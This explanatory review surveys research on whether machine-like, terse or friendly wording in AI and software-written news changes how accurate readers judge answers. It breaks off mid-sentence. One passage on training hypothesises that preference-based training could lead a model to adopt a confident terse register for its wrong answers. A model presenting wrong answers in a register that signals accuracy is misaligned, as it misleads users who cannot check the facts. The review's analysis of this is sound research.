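# Machine-Like Language and the Perceived Accuracy of AI Answers

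## What machine-like language is and why people might believe it

Machine-like language is impersonal, emotionally flat, technical and often terse. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write this way or give the same answer in the voice of a cheerful friend. Linguists use the word register for the manner of speaking that suits a situation, such as formal, casual or technical. Some readers may think an answer in a machine-like register is more accurate than the same answer in a friendly one. If the register has no connection with accuracy, those readers will believe some wrong answers because of how they sound.

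Suppose that someone asks a model at what temperature water boils on a mountain 3,000 metres high. The model could answer in any of these ways:

- Terse and technical: "Boiling point of water at 3,000 m: 90.0 °C. Ambient pressure: 70.1 kPa."
- Neutral: "At 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, because air pressure is lower there than at sea level."
- Friendly: "Great question! I think your water will boil at around 90 °C up at 3,000 metres, because there's less air pressing down on it. I'd give the pasta a few extra minutes, and I hope you enjoy the view!"

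| Feature | Terse and technical | Neutral | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 words | 19 words | 39 words |
| Personal pronouns | none | none | "I", "you", "your" |
| Technical words | "ambient pressure", "kPa" | "air pressure" | none |
| Hedges | none | "about" | "I think", "around" |
| Figures for the result | 90.0 °C, 70.1 kPa | 90 °C | 90 °C |
| Emotion | none | none | praise, good wishes |

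The friendly version has a human-like tone, meaning it sounds like a particular person speaking. The features in the table can occur separately. "Ninety degrees" is terse but not technical, and a long answer can be impersonal. Some of the features also change what the answer claims. "90.0 °C" is a stronger claim than "about 90 °C", and unusual air pressure can make the exact figure wrong while the rounded one is still right. Some researchers have therefore tested brevity, technical words, certainty and exact figures one at a time.

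### What users call machine-like

Users have their own ideas of what sounds like a machine. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed answers from the language model GPT-4 to nineteen people at Harvard, nearly all of them graduate students. Each participant considered one question: who invented the light bulb, a logic puzzle about siblings, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how a senior engineer can keep a healthy work-life balance. They saw one answer in one condition and ten at once in two others, and rated what they saw on several scales, including one from "Machinelike" to "Humanlike". The number of answers made no statistically significant difference to the ratings.

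In the interviews, one participant found an answer "a bit too formal", compared it to a textbook, and said a professor would have spoken more colloquially. Another was reminded of Wikipedia. Others felt that empathy, emotion or a follow-up question was missing, and one said a person would have shared the credit for an invention more generously.

Participants who had asked for advice found short, general answers machine-like, but for the question about the light bulb, long, detailed answers seemed machine-like because, as one participant put it, "a human would simply say Thomas Edison". Brevity alone is therefore a poor marker of machine-like language. These participants seem to have noticed when an answer differed from what a person would say in the same situation.

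Most participants came from computer science programmes, so other users may perceive the answers differently. The interviewers asked about human-likeness and trust separately, and the comments do not show whether machine-like answers seemed more accurate. When participants talked about accuracy, several pointed to agreement among the ten answers.

### The machine heuristic

The usual reason for expecting people to believe machine-like language is the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is more objective and precise than a person. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) presented it as one of many shortcuts that people use to judge information online, where the real source is often hard to identify. In this model, a feature of the technology supplies a cue, the cue brings a rule of thumb to mind, and the person uses that rule to judge quality and credibility. This requires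 that the person notices the cue and that the rule comes readily to mind and is relevant to the judgement. For example, a long message can trigger the rule that length implies strength before the reader has weighed its arguments, and that rule would favour a wordy answer over a terse one.

Sundar drew on an experiment he had run with Clifford Nass, another communication researcher. Participants read identical online news stories and were told that news editors, other users, the computer or they themselves had selected the stories. They rated the stories higher in quality when they believed the computer had chosen them than when they believed editors had. Sundar thought this was probably because people assume machines are free of ideological bias. Participants rated the stories highest when they believed other users had chosen them, which he attributed to a different shortcut, following the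 crowd.

A later experiment tested whether the effect depends on what people already believe about machines. In Sundar and Kim's (2019) *Machine Heuristic*, 160 people booked a flight through a chat agent, either a machine or a human, which then asked for their credit card details. People were more willing to give the details to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the difference was much larger among those who already believed that machines are more trustworthy, and the type of agent made no difference to those who did not. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and the study concerned trust in a machine to keep data safe, which does not require believing that its answers are accurate.

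Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire to measure the belief itself. They surveyed 270 people with open-ended questions, turned the replies into questionnaire items, and gave these to 448 more people. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which questions people answer alike, to group the items, and confirmed the structure in a survey of another 411 people. The result was a seven-item scale and six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Expert" and "fair" would support belief in an answer. "Rigid" is less clearly praise, but a reader might take it as a sign that a machine will not distort the facts to please anyone.

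### From machines to language that sounds like one

All of this work concerns beliefs about machines, not about language that merely sounds machine-like. In 2008, Sundar conjectured that an interface that looks machine-like may trigger the machine heuristic and that a human-like appearance is likely to weaken it. He was writing about interfaces in general and did not test prose style.

A person who uses ChatGPT knows that a machine is answering, whatever the tone, so a terse reply gives no new information about the source. It could still matter by keeping the machine in the reader's mind, while a chatty reply lets the reader forget it. This idea fits Sundar's remark in the Penn State release that firm believers need only subtle signs of a machine in the design.

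Other evidence suggests that the belief can influence people even without machine-like language. *When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) reports interviews with 30 adults who in 2023 had looked into science-related questions with Google Search and Bing-Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. Many assumed that Bing-Chat was correct because it was a chatbot, even though it answered conversationally. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated short factual claims attributed to a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic rated the claims as more accurate, but the type of author had no significant effect across the whole sample. It made a difference only among people who strongly endorsed the heuristic, in an analysis added afterwards. The questionnaires used to measure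 the heuristic may therefore partly measure a general readiness to believe.

People may also trust machine-like prose because they associate it with editors and experts, rather than with machines. The Harvard participants compared machine-like answers to textbooks and Wikipedia. Sundar described a similar shortcut for web pages, where a site that looks like a newspaper gains credibility because people associate print with stricter checking. If this explanation is right, a terse technical answer should gain just as much credibility when readers think a person wrote it.

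### Reasons to expect the opposite

People hold both favourable and unfavourable beliefs about machines. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguished a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgements. Their study was about content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from online platforms. They found that trust in other people, fear of AI, experience with technology and political ideology helped predict which heuristic a person would apply. People who distrusted other humans tended to think better of machines.

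The same machine-like answer could therefore seem more believable to one reader and less believable to another, and the effect may also depend on the subject. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* (2024) summarises research on algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human for subjective tasks and moral decisions because they think machines lack a mind and emotions. On this view, machine-like language should help most when the answer is a fact, such as a boiling point, and least when it is advice about a friendship.

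A second line of research starts from the idea that computers are social actors. In the 1990s Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know computers have no feelings. For instance, people did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier. On this view, the habits that make people trust a friendly person also lead them to trust a friendly answer more. Swoopes and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted an AI agent less when they did not see it as human-like. Human-like design may also soften the effect of mistakes. In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) found in two experiments that a chatbot's minor errors seemed more normal to users when the chatbot seemed more human.

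The social view also has a problem: when researchers repeated early experiments some thirty years later, they found that people no longer treated desktop computers socially, perhaps because they had grown used to them. Sundar proposed that the machine heuristic may alternate with a "social presence" heuristic, the sense of dealing with a social being. He suggested that the machine heuristic helps with objective material and social presence with emotional material, and he listed language among the cues that strengthen social presence. The social view and the machine heuristic thus make opposite predictions about a friendly answer to a factual question. Experiments in which researchers made chatbots seem more or less human are a natural test of these predictions.

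### Register, label and content

Any such experiment can independently vary an answer's register, its source label (who readers are told it comes from) and whether its content is right. An answer from a doctor or a chatbot can be terse or warm, and either can be mistaken.

An answer's label and its text can have opposite effects on trust. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports a survey in which participants trusted health answers written by a language model more than answers written by human professionals. They also trusted answers labelled as a human professional's more than answers labelled as AI, regardless of who had written them. A comparison of only correctly labelled answers could not have separated the two effects, which might have cancelled out. The model's answers may also have differed from the professionals' in length, clarity,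 warmth and substance, so the greater trust in them is not evidence for the effect of a machine-like register.

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people the same four short health texts, two true and two false, as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Presentation made no significant difference to the credibility of the true texts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the false ones averaged 2.17 for credibility as an article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. The forum post's higher score suggests that coming from a machine is not what made the false claims believable. However, the formats differed in more than the label. The article had a photograph, and the forum post had a username that suggested medical expertise.

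Neither study isolates register. To do that, a researcher has to keep the claim and the label the same and rewrite only the manner.

### Liking, believing and relying

Studies also differ in whether they measure preference, perceived accuracy, or reliance. Preference is which answer people like or choose, perceived accuracy is how likely they think an answer is to be correct, and reliance is acting on an answer or adopting it. A reader may prefer the friendly answer about boiling water and still think the terse one more likely to be correct. Preferences about manner also vary between people. Mays and Novozhilova (2026), in *AI humanizers, pragmatists, skeptics*, sorted 601 survey participants into one group that expected empathy from AI, another that expected cognitive ability, and a third that wanted few human-like traits and a focus on the task.

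The word "trust" often covers all of these. The trust questionnaire that Swoopes and colleagues used includes statements about liking to use the system, thinking its knowledge is sound, and believing it over oneself when in doubt. The average rating of such statements can rise because people enjoy using a chatbot, even if their view of its accuracy hasn't changed.

People can say they rely on a system without acting on its answers, so behaviour is a stricter measure of reliance than self-report. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures what it calls subjective reliance with statements such as "I would feel comfortable acting on the information given to me". *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants answered 67% of questions correctly when a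 system named Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. A gap that wide suggests that many of them adopted Theta's answers, although the questions may also have differed in difficulty. Participants were slightly more confident in their own answers when Theta was wrong (5.10 against 4.82), so asking only about confidence would not have revealed the lower accuracy.

### When a manner of speaking predicts accuracy

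Believing terse answers more than others is sometimes reasonable. It depends on cue validity, which is how well a surface feature, such as terseness, predicts that an answer is correct.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and that 50% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones are terse. Then 30 terse answers are correct and 12 are wrong, so the chance that a terse answer is correct is 30 / (30 + 12), or about 71%. For the remaining answers, the chance is 30 / (30 + 28), or about 52%. A reader who learns from experience to believe this model's terse answers more than its other answers is therefore right to do so.

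Now suppose the model also starts using the terse register for half of its wrong answers. It still answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly.

| Per 100 answers | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Terse and correct | 30 | 30 |
| Terse and wrong | 12 | 20 |
| Other and correct | 30 | 30 |
| Other and wrong | 28 | 20 |
| Chance that a terse answer is correct | 71% | 60% |
| Chance that another answer is correct | 52% | 60% |

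Terse answers are now no more likely to be correct than other answers, because the model uses the terse register equally often whether it is right or wrong. Readers who go by their old experience still assume that 71% of terse answers are correct, which is 11 percentage points too high. A reader who accepts every terse answer and checks all the others used to let 12 errors through and now lets through 20. Readers can't detect the change from the terse answers themselves. They would have to find out later which answers were wrong, and people who ask a model about things they don't know often can't do that.

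Training is one way such a change could happen. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Many also collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with a mark on the one a person chose. They use these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and use its scores to train the first. The marks do not include the reasons for people's choices. If people cannot check the facts and choose terse answers because these seem more accurate, the reward model can come to score terse answers higher whether they are right or wrong, and the language model can learn to write tersely when it is wrong. If people prefer warmth, the same process would push the model towards a friendly voice instead.

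## News articles written by software

Before chatbots became common, publishers used software to write short news articles about football matches, company earnings and the weather. Researchers could take two articles about the same event, one by a journalist and one by software, and attribute either article to either source. They could separately measure how readers respond to a machine's prose and to being told that a machine wrote it.

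### How the software turned data into prose

In *Automated Journalism*, Graefe and Bohlken (2020) trace software-written news to a 1970 proposal for automatic weather forecasts. People wrote statements in advance and matched each one to a combination of wind speed, precipitation and temperature. The program then printed the statements that fitted a forecasting model's output. News software of the 2010s used similar rules to choose among prewritten statements.

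Software writes a news article in four steps, according to *Journalist versus news consumer* (van der Kaa and Krahmer, 2014). The program selects the information to report, puts it in order, chooses the content and wording of each sentence, and produces grammatical text. Suppose a table gives the result Rovers 3, United 0, with goals in minutes 12, 40 and 77. A template might have blanks for the winner, the loser, the score and the day, and a rule might replace "beat" with "thrashed" when the margin is three goals or more. The software would then write, "Rovers thrashed United 3–0 on Saturday, with goals in the 12th, 40th and 77th minutes." The same template can serve every match in the league. *Automating the News* (Diakopoulos, 2019) describes how the football service Klackspark used such software to publish factual summaries of local matches, each roughly a hundred words long.

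The software's prose was impersonal, formulaic and full of figures. In *Human journalists hate robot journalists, says new report*, Tait (2017) quotes a senior CNN writer who called one automated article "throw away and repetitive". Thurman, in *Too many numbers and worse word choice*, reports a study in which 3,135 people in the UK each read one of 24 published articles. The articles formed twelve pairs, each with one article produced with automation and one written by hand from the same data and with the same angle. Even though journalists had edited the automated articles, readers found them harder to understand, partly because of the word choice and the handling of numbers.

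### The first experiments

Christer Clerwall of Karlstad University in Sweden published "Enter the Robot Journalist" in 2014. *For News Consumers*, a guide from Columbia University's Tow Center, calls it the first study of its kind. Forty-six Swedish students of media and communication read an English-language report on an American football game. Some read a version written by a journalist, and the others read one written by software. Neither version had a byline, so Clerwall varied who wrote the report but not who readers were told had written it.

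The students rated the article's credibility, including whether it was trustworthy and objective, and its readability, including whether it was clear and pleasant to read. Clerwall did not measure journalistic expertise separately. The software's article scored slightly higher for credibility, and the journalist's scored slightly higher for readability. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, notes that the only statistically significant difference among Clerwall's twelve measures was that the journalist's article was more pleasant to read. The students also could not tell whether software or a journalist had written the article they read. Because the study had so few readers and only one article of each kind, the software's higher credibility score could easily be due to chance.

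In the same year, van der Kaa and Krahmer instead varied only the stated author. They showed software-style articles about football or share prices to 232 Dutch speakers, telling some that a computer had written the text and others that a journalist had. Among the 168 ordinary news readers, the label made no significant difference to perceived trustworthiness or expertise. The 64 journalists trusted a supposed journalist more than a supposed computer (2.48 against 2.00 on a five-point scale).

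### Separating the text from the label

*Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2016) combined the two designs. The researchers recruited 986 members of a German online panel, who were better educated than the general public. Each person read one article about a second-division football match and one about a German carmaker's shares. For each topic, the researchers had a journalist's article from a German website and a software-written article from the Fraunhofer Institute, a research organisation. They varied the declared author independently of the actual one, so a reader might see either text under either byline.

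Readers rated the articles on three scales from 1 to 5. The credibility scale combined "accurate", "trustworthy", "fair" and "reliable", which makes it the closest of the three to perceived accuracy. Readability combined "entertaining", "interesting", "vivid" and "well written". Expertise combined "coherent", "concise", "comprehensive" and "descriptive".

| Topic | Actual author | Byline | Credibility | Readability | Expertise |
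|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Journalist | Journalist | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Finance | Journalist | Algorithm | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Finance | Software | Journalist | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Finance | Software | Algorithm | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Football | Journalist | Journalist | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Football | Journalist | Algorithm | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Football | Software | Journalist | 3.9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
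| Football | Software | Algorithm | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

Who actually wrote an article affected its ratings more than the byline did. Software-written articles scored higher than human-written ones for credibility (r = 0.20) and expertise (r = 0.10) but lower for readability (r = 0.27). Here r measures the strength of an effect from 0 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in ratings that the effect accounts for. The actual author therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in credibility. A journalist's byline, however, raised credibility slightly (r = 0.05), accounting for well under 1% of the variation. It raised readability a little more (r = 0.11) and had no significant effect on expertise.

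The advantage of the software's text did not depend significantly on the byline. Readers rated its credibility 3.7 for finance and 3.9 for football whether they thought a journalist or an algorithm had written it. This fits the idea that people trust plain, factual prose because they associate it with editors and experts. If they trusted it because they associate it with machines, the algorithm byline would probably have raised the ratings, but it did not. Nine master's students who tried to pick out the software's articles beforehand were right only about half the time, so the prose did not clearly sound like a machine's.

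Graefe and colleagues also tested whether readers rate software-written articles higher because they expect little and are pleasantly surprised. If so, a journalist's article should score higher when it is attributed to an algorithm. Instead, its credibility was 0.2 points lower for both topics.

The researchers removed pictures from the articles but made no other edits, so the journalist's and the software's texts may have differed in which facts they reported as well as in how they were written. The experiment also used only one pair of articles per topic. The software's lead in credibility was 0.4 to 0.6 points for finance but only 0.1 to 0.3 for football, so much of the overall effect may come from one weak finance article. *Algorithms in the newsroom?*, a study of 300 European readers, found the opposite pattern: automated text was significantly more credible only for sport.

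### What the pooled studies show

Graefe and Bohlken's meta-analysis combined the results of twelve experiments with 4,473 participants. It included the German experiment but not Clerwall's, which did not report effect sizes. Effect size was measured with Cohen's d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread. Positive values favour journalists and negative values favour software.

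| Rating | Same text, different byline | Different text, no byline | Different text, true byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 (author), −0.6 (text) |
| Quality | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Readability | 1.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

Across all comparisons the difference in credibility was zero, but different kinds of study had opposite results. Readers found articles more credible when they had a human byline. Without a byline, they found journalists' and software's articles equally credible, so the advantage of the software's text in the German experiment is not a general rule. When the bylines were true, readers found software's articles more credible than journalists'. This was probably because of the articles themselves, since an algorithm's byline tends to lower ratings. Graefe and Bohlken warn that such differences may only reflect the quality of the particular articles.

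The readability figures look far too large. In the German experiment, the largest of the twelve, the software's articles scored about half a point lower for readability (r = 0.27, or a d of roughly 0.6). The pooled estimate is 2.8, which would be a gap of more than two points out of five if ratings were similarly spread. The estimate of 0.5 for a byline's effect on credibility may also be too high, because the German experiment implies a d of about 0.1.

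*The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024), a later review of 30 experiments, found that machine authorship slightly reduced credibility but had no overall effect on how people evaluated the news. A more recent meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park, covering 41 effect sizes from 31 studies, also found a small penalty for news labelled as AI-written.

The two reviews disagree about when the label matters most. Wang and Huang found that it had a more negative effect on news evaluations when a machine had actually written the article, while Kim and colleagues found that it reduced credibility more when a human had written it. The reviews analysed different outcomes, which may explain the disagreement, but neither result is a firm basis for predicting the combined effect of a label and a writing style.

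Credibility scales also mix accuracy with other qualities. Waddell measured these separately in an experiment with 820 Americans, who read an article about the weather or the stock market. The text was the same whether it was credited to a human reporter or an "algorithm reporter". Accuracy ratings did not differ significantly (5.13 out of 7 for the human and 5.03 for the algorithm), but readers rated the human's article as more trustworthy (4.96 against 4.69) and more authentic (5.07 against 4.64). An article credited to software can therefore score lower on a general credibility scale even when readers think it is just as accurate.

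Many readers also overlook bylines. When Waddell didn't tell participants in advance who wrote an article, at most 53% could say afterwards whether the author was a human or an algorithm. With advance notice, about 98% could, and the byline significantly affected the combined credibility score only in that case. Some earlier studies that found no effect may have tested labels that few people noticed.

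### Belief in machines and belief in their news

People who hold the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective, should find news more accurate when it has an AI byline. In the news-bot experiment by Jung and colleagues, people who endorsed the heuristic rated the news as more accurate, more objective and less biased, and its source as more credible. However, labelling the source as human or AI had no significant effect on these ratings in the full sample. Jung and colleagues call this the "evanishing effect", meaning that people recognise whether the source is human or AI, but this does not consistently change their judgement.

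Waddell found a similar pattern. Participants who agreed more strongly that news written by an algorithm must be objective and unbiased also found the article more credible, but the algorithm byline did not significantly increase that agreement. In both experiments, people with a stronger belief in machine objectivity gave higher ratings, but neither experiment shows that identifying the source as a machine leads most readers to apply that belief.

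People may not trust a machine more even when they think it is less biased. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an experiment on political news, participants saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but trusted the humans more.

### From templates to chatbots

The older experiments tested template software, which works very differently from a language model. A template can only print a score that is in its data, so its mistakes come from wrong data or faulty rules. A language model composes text from patterns learned in training. Unless it looks up the result, it can write that Rovers won 3–0 with goals in the 12th, 40th and 77th minutes even if the match never took place. Graefe and Bohlken point out that automation began with weather and finance because good data were available there. Plain, figure-heavy prose may therefore have been a more valid cue to accuracy in automated news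 than it is in a chatbot's answers. This is an inference, because Graefe and colleagues measured readers' impressions, not the number of errors in the articles.

Readers may have learned to trust such prose from news agency reports, stock tables and weather forecasts, where exact figures usually come from records. If so, they could extend that trust to language models, whose figures may not come from any record. Readers probably did not learn this trust from news software, because few of them could recognise its writing.

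The results about labels, rather than register, carry over more easily, since text can be labelled "AI" whatever technology produced it. In Ptaszek and Metzger's (2026) *Equally Credible?*, people found news articles and social media posts mostly equal in credibility whether they were labelled as AI-written or human-written, though they rated posts labelled as human-written slightly more credible. The Debrief reports a study in which 433 people rated posts about health topics such as food safety and heart health. A notice that the text was AI-generated made accurate posts less credible and often made false posts more credible.

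The news experiments also covered a narrow range of writing styles. Journalists' reports on football and share prices are more vivid than template text, but they too are mostly impersonal. Unlike a friendly chatbot, they rarely greet the reader, say "I" or offer sympathy.

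## Chatbots made to seem more or less human

The news experiments compared two kinds of impersonal prose. Chatbot experiments cover a wider range because researchers can give the same chatbot a lively or mechanical voice, have it call itself "I" or "the system", or add praise and emojis to its answers. If Sundar was right that a machine-like interface triggers the machine heuristic and a human-like one weakens it, people should find the less human version more accurate. Most of these experiments do not support this prediction, though few changed only the wording.

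### Static pages and unfolding chats

In February 2024, researchers in Germany tested the prediction with 1,059 adults. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read accurate information about its possible risks. Half received the information from a chatbot called ChatAI, and half from a human scientist answering questions online. The information appeared either in a dynamic format, with messages arriving one after another with typing indicators, as in a live chat, or in a static format, with the same content shown all at once under headings.

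Participants rated the dynamic format as more objective than the static one (β = 0.19, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations). They also found its source more trustworthy and its information more credible. The researchers had expected the static format to seem more objective, because a live conversation might weaken the machine heuristic.

The effect of the format on objectivity did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the scientist. If the static page had worked by reminding people of a machine, it should have mattered mainly for the chatbot. After seeing the result, the researchers offered two other explanations but tested neither. One is that quick replies leave little time to make up something misleading. The other is that a live chat resembles ordinary conversation, in which people usually assume that others are telling the truth.

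The static format captures only a small part of machine-like language. It removes the timing of a conversation and adds headings, which make the text look more like a reference page, but it does not make the sentences shorter, more technical or less personal. Real chatbots also type out their answers, so by 2024 the dynamic format may have reminded some participants of ChatGPT rather than of a person. The experiment is good evidence that information does not seem less objective when it is presented as a live chat, but it provides little evidence about the effect of terse or technical wording.

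Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). The effect sizes were f = 0.31 for trustworthiness and f = 0.20 for credibility. Cohen's f compares the differences between groups with the spread of ratings within them, and by convention 0.10 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.40 large. Participants also rated the scientist as more objective, the opposite of what the machine heuristic implies. However, this scientist was a professor, and the information ended by recommending the sunscreen, so participants may have thought the question needed expert judgement.

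Ratings of objectivity and credibility were very closely related (β = 0.86). The researchers concluded that people believed the scientist more because they saw the scientist as more objective. Participants may also have formed one general impression of the source and given it similar ratings on both scales.

In an earlier experiment, in October 2023, the same team had tested whether a disclaimer would weaken belief in the chatbot's objectivity. All 508 participants read a conversation between a user and ChatAI, and about half also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on trustworthiness (f = 0.07) or credibility (f = 0.06). It lowered perceived objectivity slightly (f = 0.10), but the researchers had decided in advance to disregard effects below 0.15. More than half of the participants failed a question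 about the notice afterwards, but excluding them did not change the result. Participants' general attitudes to chatbots predicted how credible they found the information far better than the notice did (f = 0.51).

### Noticing errors

All the information about sunscreen was correct, so these experiments could not show whether a conversational format makes errors harder to notice. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments with 556 and 666 participants, reported in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. They wrote short answers to general questions, such as how many people died on the Titanic and what to do if you meet a wolf. Each participant received the answers in one of three formats: a static page from Wikipedia, a recording of ChatGPT typing, or a video of the voice assistant Alexa speaking.

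Half of the answers contained errors. Some errors were factual, and others were contradictions that a careful reader could spot without knowing the subject. For instance, one answer advised making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was, and the researchers compared the ratings of correct and faulty answers. A large gap between these ratings means that people noticed the errors.

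In the first experiment, the gap was smaller for Alexa than for either kind of text, and the two kinds of text did not differ significantly. In the second, the gap was smaller for both Alexa and ChatGPT than for the static page. Only the disadvantage of speech appeared in both experiments, and the evidence that typed-out text hides errors comes only from the second. The effects were also modest. After setting aside the other factors, the interaction between format and accuracy explained about 3% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second.

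The second experiment included unbranded versions of all three formats. Removing the names made no significant difference, so the reputations of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa probably do not explain the results. When Anderl and colleagues asked about sources in general, participants rated online encyclopedias the most trustworthy, but they rated particular statements as more credible when a chatbot or voice assistant delivered them. People's stated trust in a type of source can therefore be a poor guide to how credible they find its statements.

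The Polish experiment on health texts by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero had a similar result. The gap between its true and false texts was 0.99 points for articles, 0.53 for ChatGPT conversations and 0.37 for forum posts. Frequent users of language models were no better or worse than others at telling true from false. Among people who saw the ChatGPT version, frequency of use had almost no correlation with credibility ratings (r = 0.01).

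In both studies, the conversational format mainly raised the credibility of false statements. This is a disadvantage for readers, although it looks like an advantage for chatbots in an average credibility score. The results also don't mean that people distrust encyclopedic prose. Anderl and colleagues adapted their answers from Wikipedia and similar sources and kept the content the same in every format, so the ChatGPT and Alexa groups also received impersonal, factual prose, but in a conversational setting. They mention another study with a less obviously conversational setting, in which people found information equally credible in the style of Wikipedia, ChatGPT or plain text.

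### Speech and the word "I"

In another large experiment, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024, *Believing Anthropomorphism*) had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 interact with a simulated language model. Some participants only read its answers, while others also heard them. The answers referred to the model either as "I" or as "the system". Participants who heard the answers attributed more human characteristics to the model and rated its information as more accurate.

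The pronoun "I" mattered less, since it raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk in only one of the contexts tested. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same two cues to compare 1,530 Americans from four generations. According to the abstract published by Google Research, speech again raised perceived accuracy, and "I" had no overall effect. The generations did not respond differently to the cues.

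This is the only experiment so far that isolates a feature of register. Replacing "I" with "the system" makes an answer sound more machine-like without changing its facts. If readers took machine-like wording as a sign of accuracy, "the system" should have had an advantage, but the only difference found favoured "I". However, changing a single pronoun may be too small a change to trigger the machine heuristic, and an answer can be thoroughly impersonal without referring to its author at all.

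Adding speech to text changes more than how human a chatbot seems, because people receive the information twice and may find it easier to follow. Comparing two voices avoids this problem. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to diagnose eight imaginary patients. Participants read each patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard an AI recommend a diagnosis, which matched their choice in half of the cases, and chose again. For four patients the AI had an expressive voice with audible breaths and hesitations, and for the other four it had a flat, low, slightly slow one. The explanations were the same for both voices.

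The AI's recommendation strongly influenced participants, who changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when it contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The voice had no significant effect on how often they did so, how confident they were or how long they took to decide. Yet participants noticed the difference between the voices. They rated the expressive one as more human-like, warmer and more trustworthy, but rated both as equally competent.

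The result for confidence is fairly precise. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence rose about one point more when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed, and this gap was almost identical for the two voices. The result for changed diagnoses is much less precise, because participants almost never changed theirs after the AI agreed with them. Participants were also mostly under 35, many came from the researchers' personal networks, and they found both voices fairly artificial. Still, anyone who had measured only trustworthiness would have expected the expressive voice to have more influence than it did.

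### Warm and neutral wording

Other researchers changed the tone of the text but not the voice or format. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. One question was which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants.

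Some participants used a neutral chatbot, and others used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", included emojis and emotional words, and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers made the warm answers by having a model rewrite the neutral ones, so the experiment tests how readers respond to warmth, not whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate. Participants could look up answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

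The main measure was reliance: whether participants chose the same answer as the chatbot. The researchers estimated how warmth changed the odds of agreement, meaning the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing, while holding factors such as trust in chatbots constant:

| Chatbot's initial answer | Odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
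| Wrong | 2.1 times as high | 0.030 |
| Correct | 1.9 times as high | 0.057 |
| All answers together | 1.6 times as high | 0.077 |

If a participant had a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, doubled odds would mean a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement when the chatbot was wrong, because only that result has a p-value below the conventional threshold of 0.05. But the estimated effect for correct answers is nearly as large, and its p-value is just above the threshold. The data fit a general increase in agreement just as well as an increase that occurs especially when the chatbot is wrong, and they do not rule out that warmth makes little difference.

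Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly. It also did not affect whether they checked other sources, which depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check.

The same researchers, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, got a different result when a chatbot argued a case. In the second experiment of *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), they told 407 people in the UK about an imaginary city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated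 the risks, and answered both questions again.

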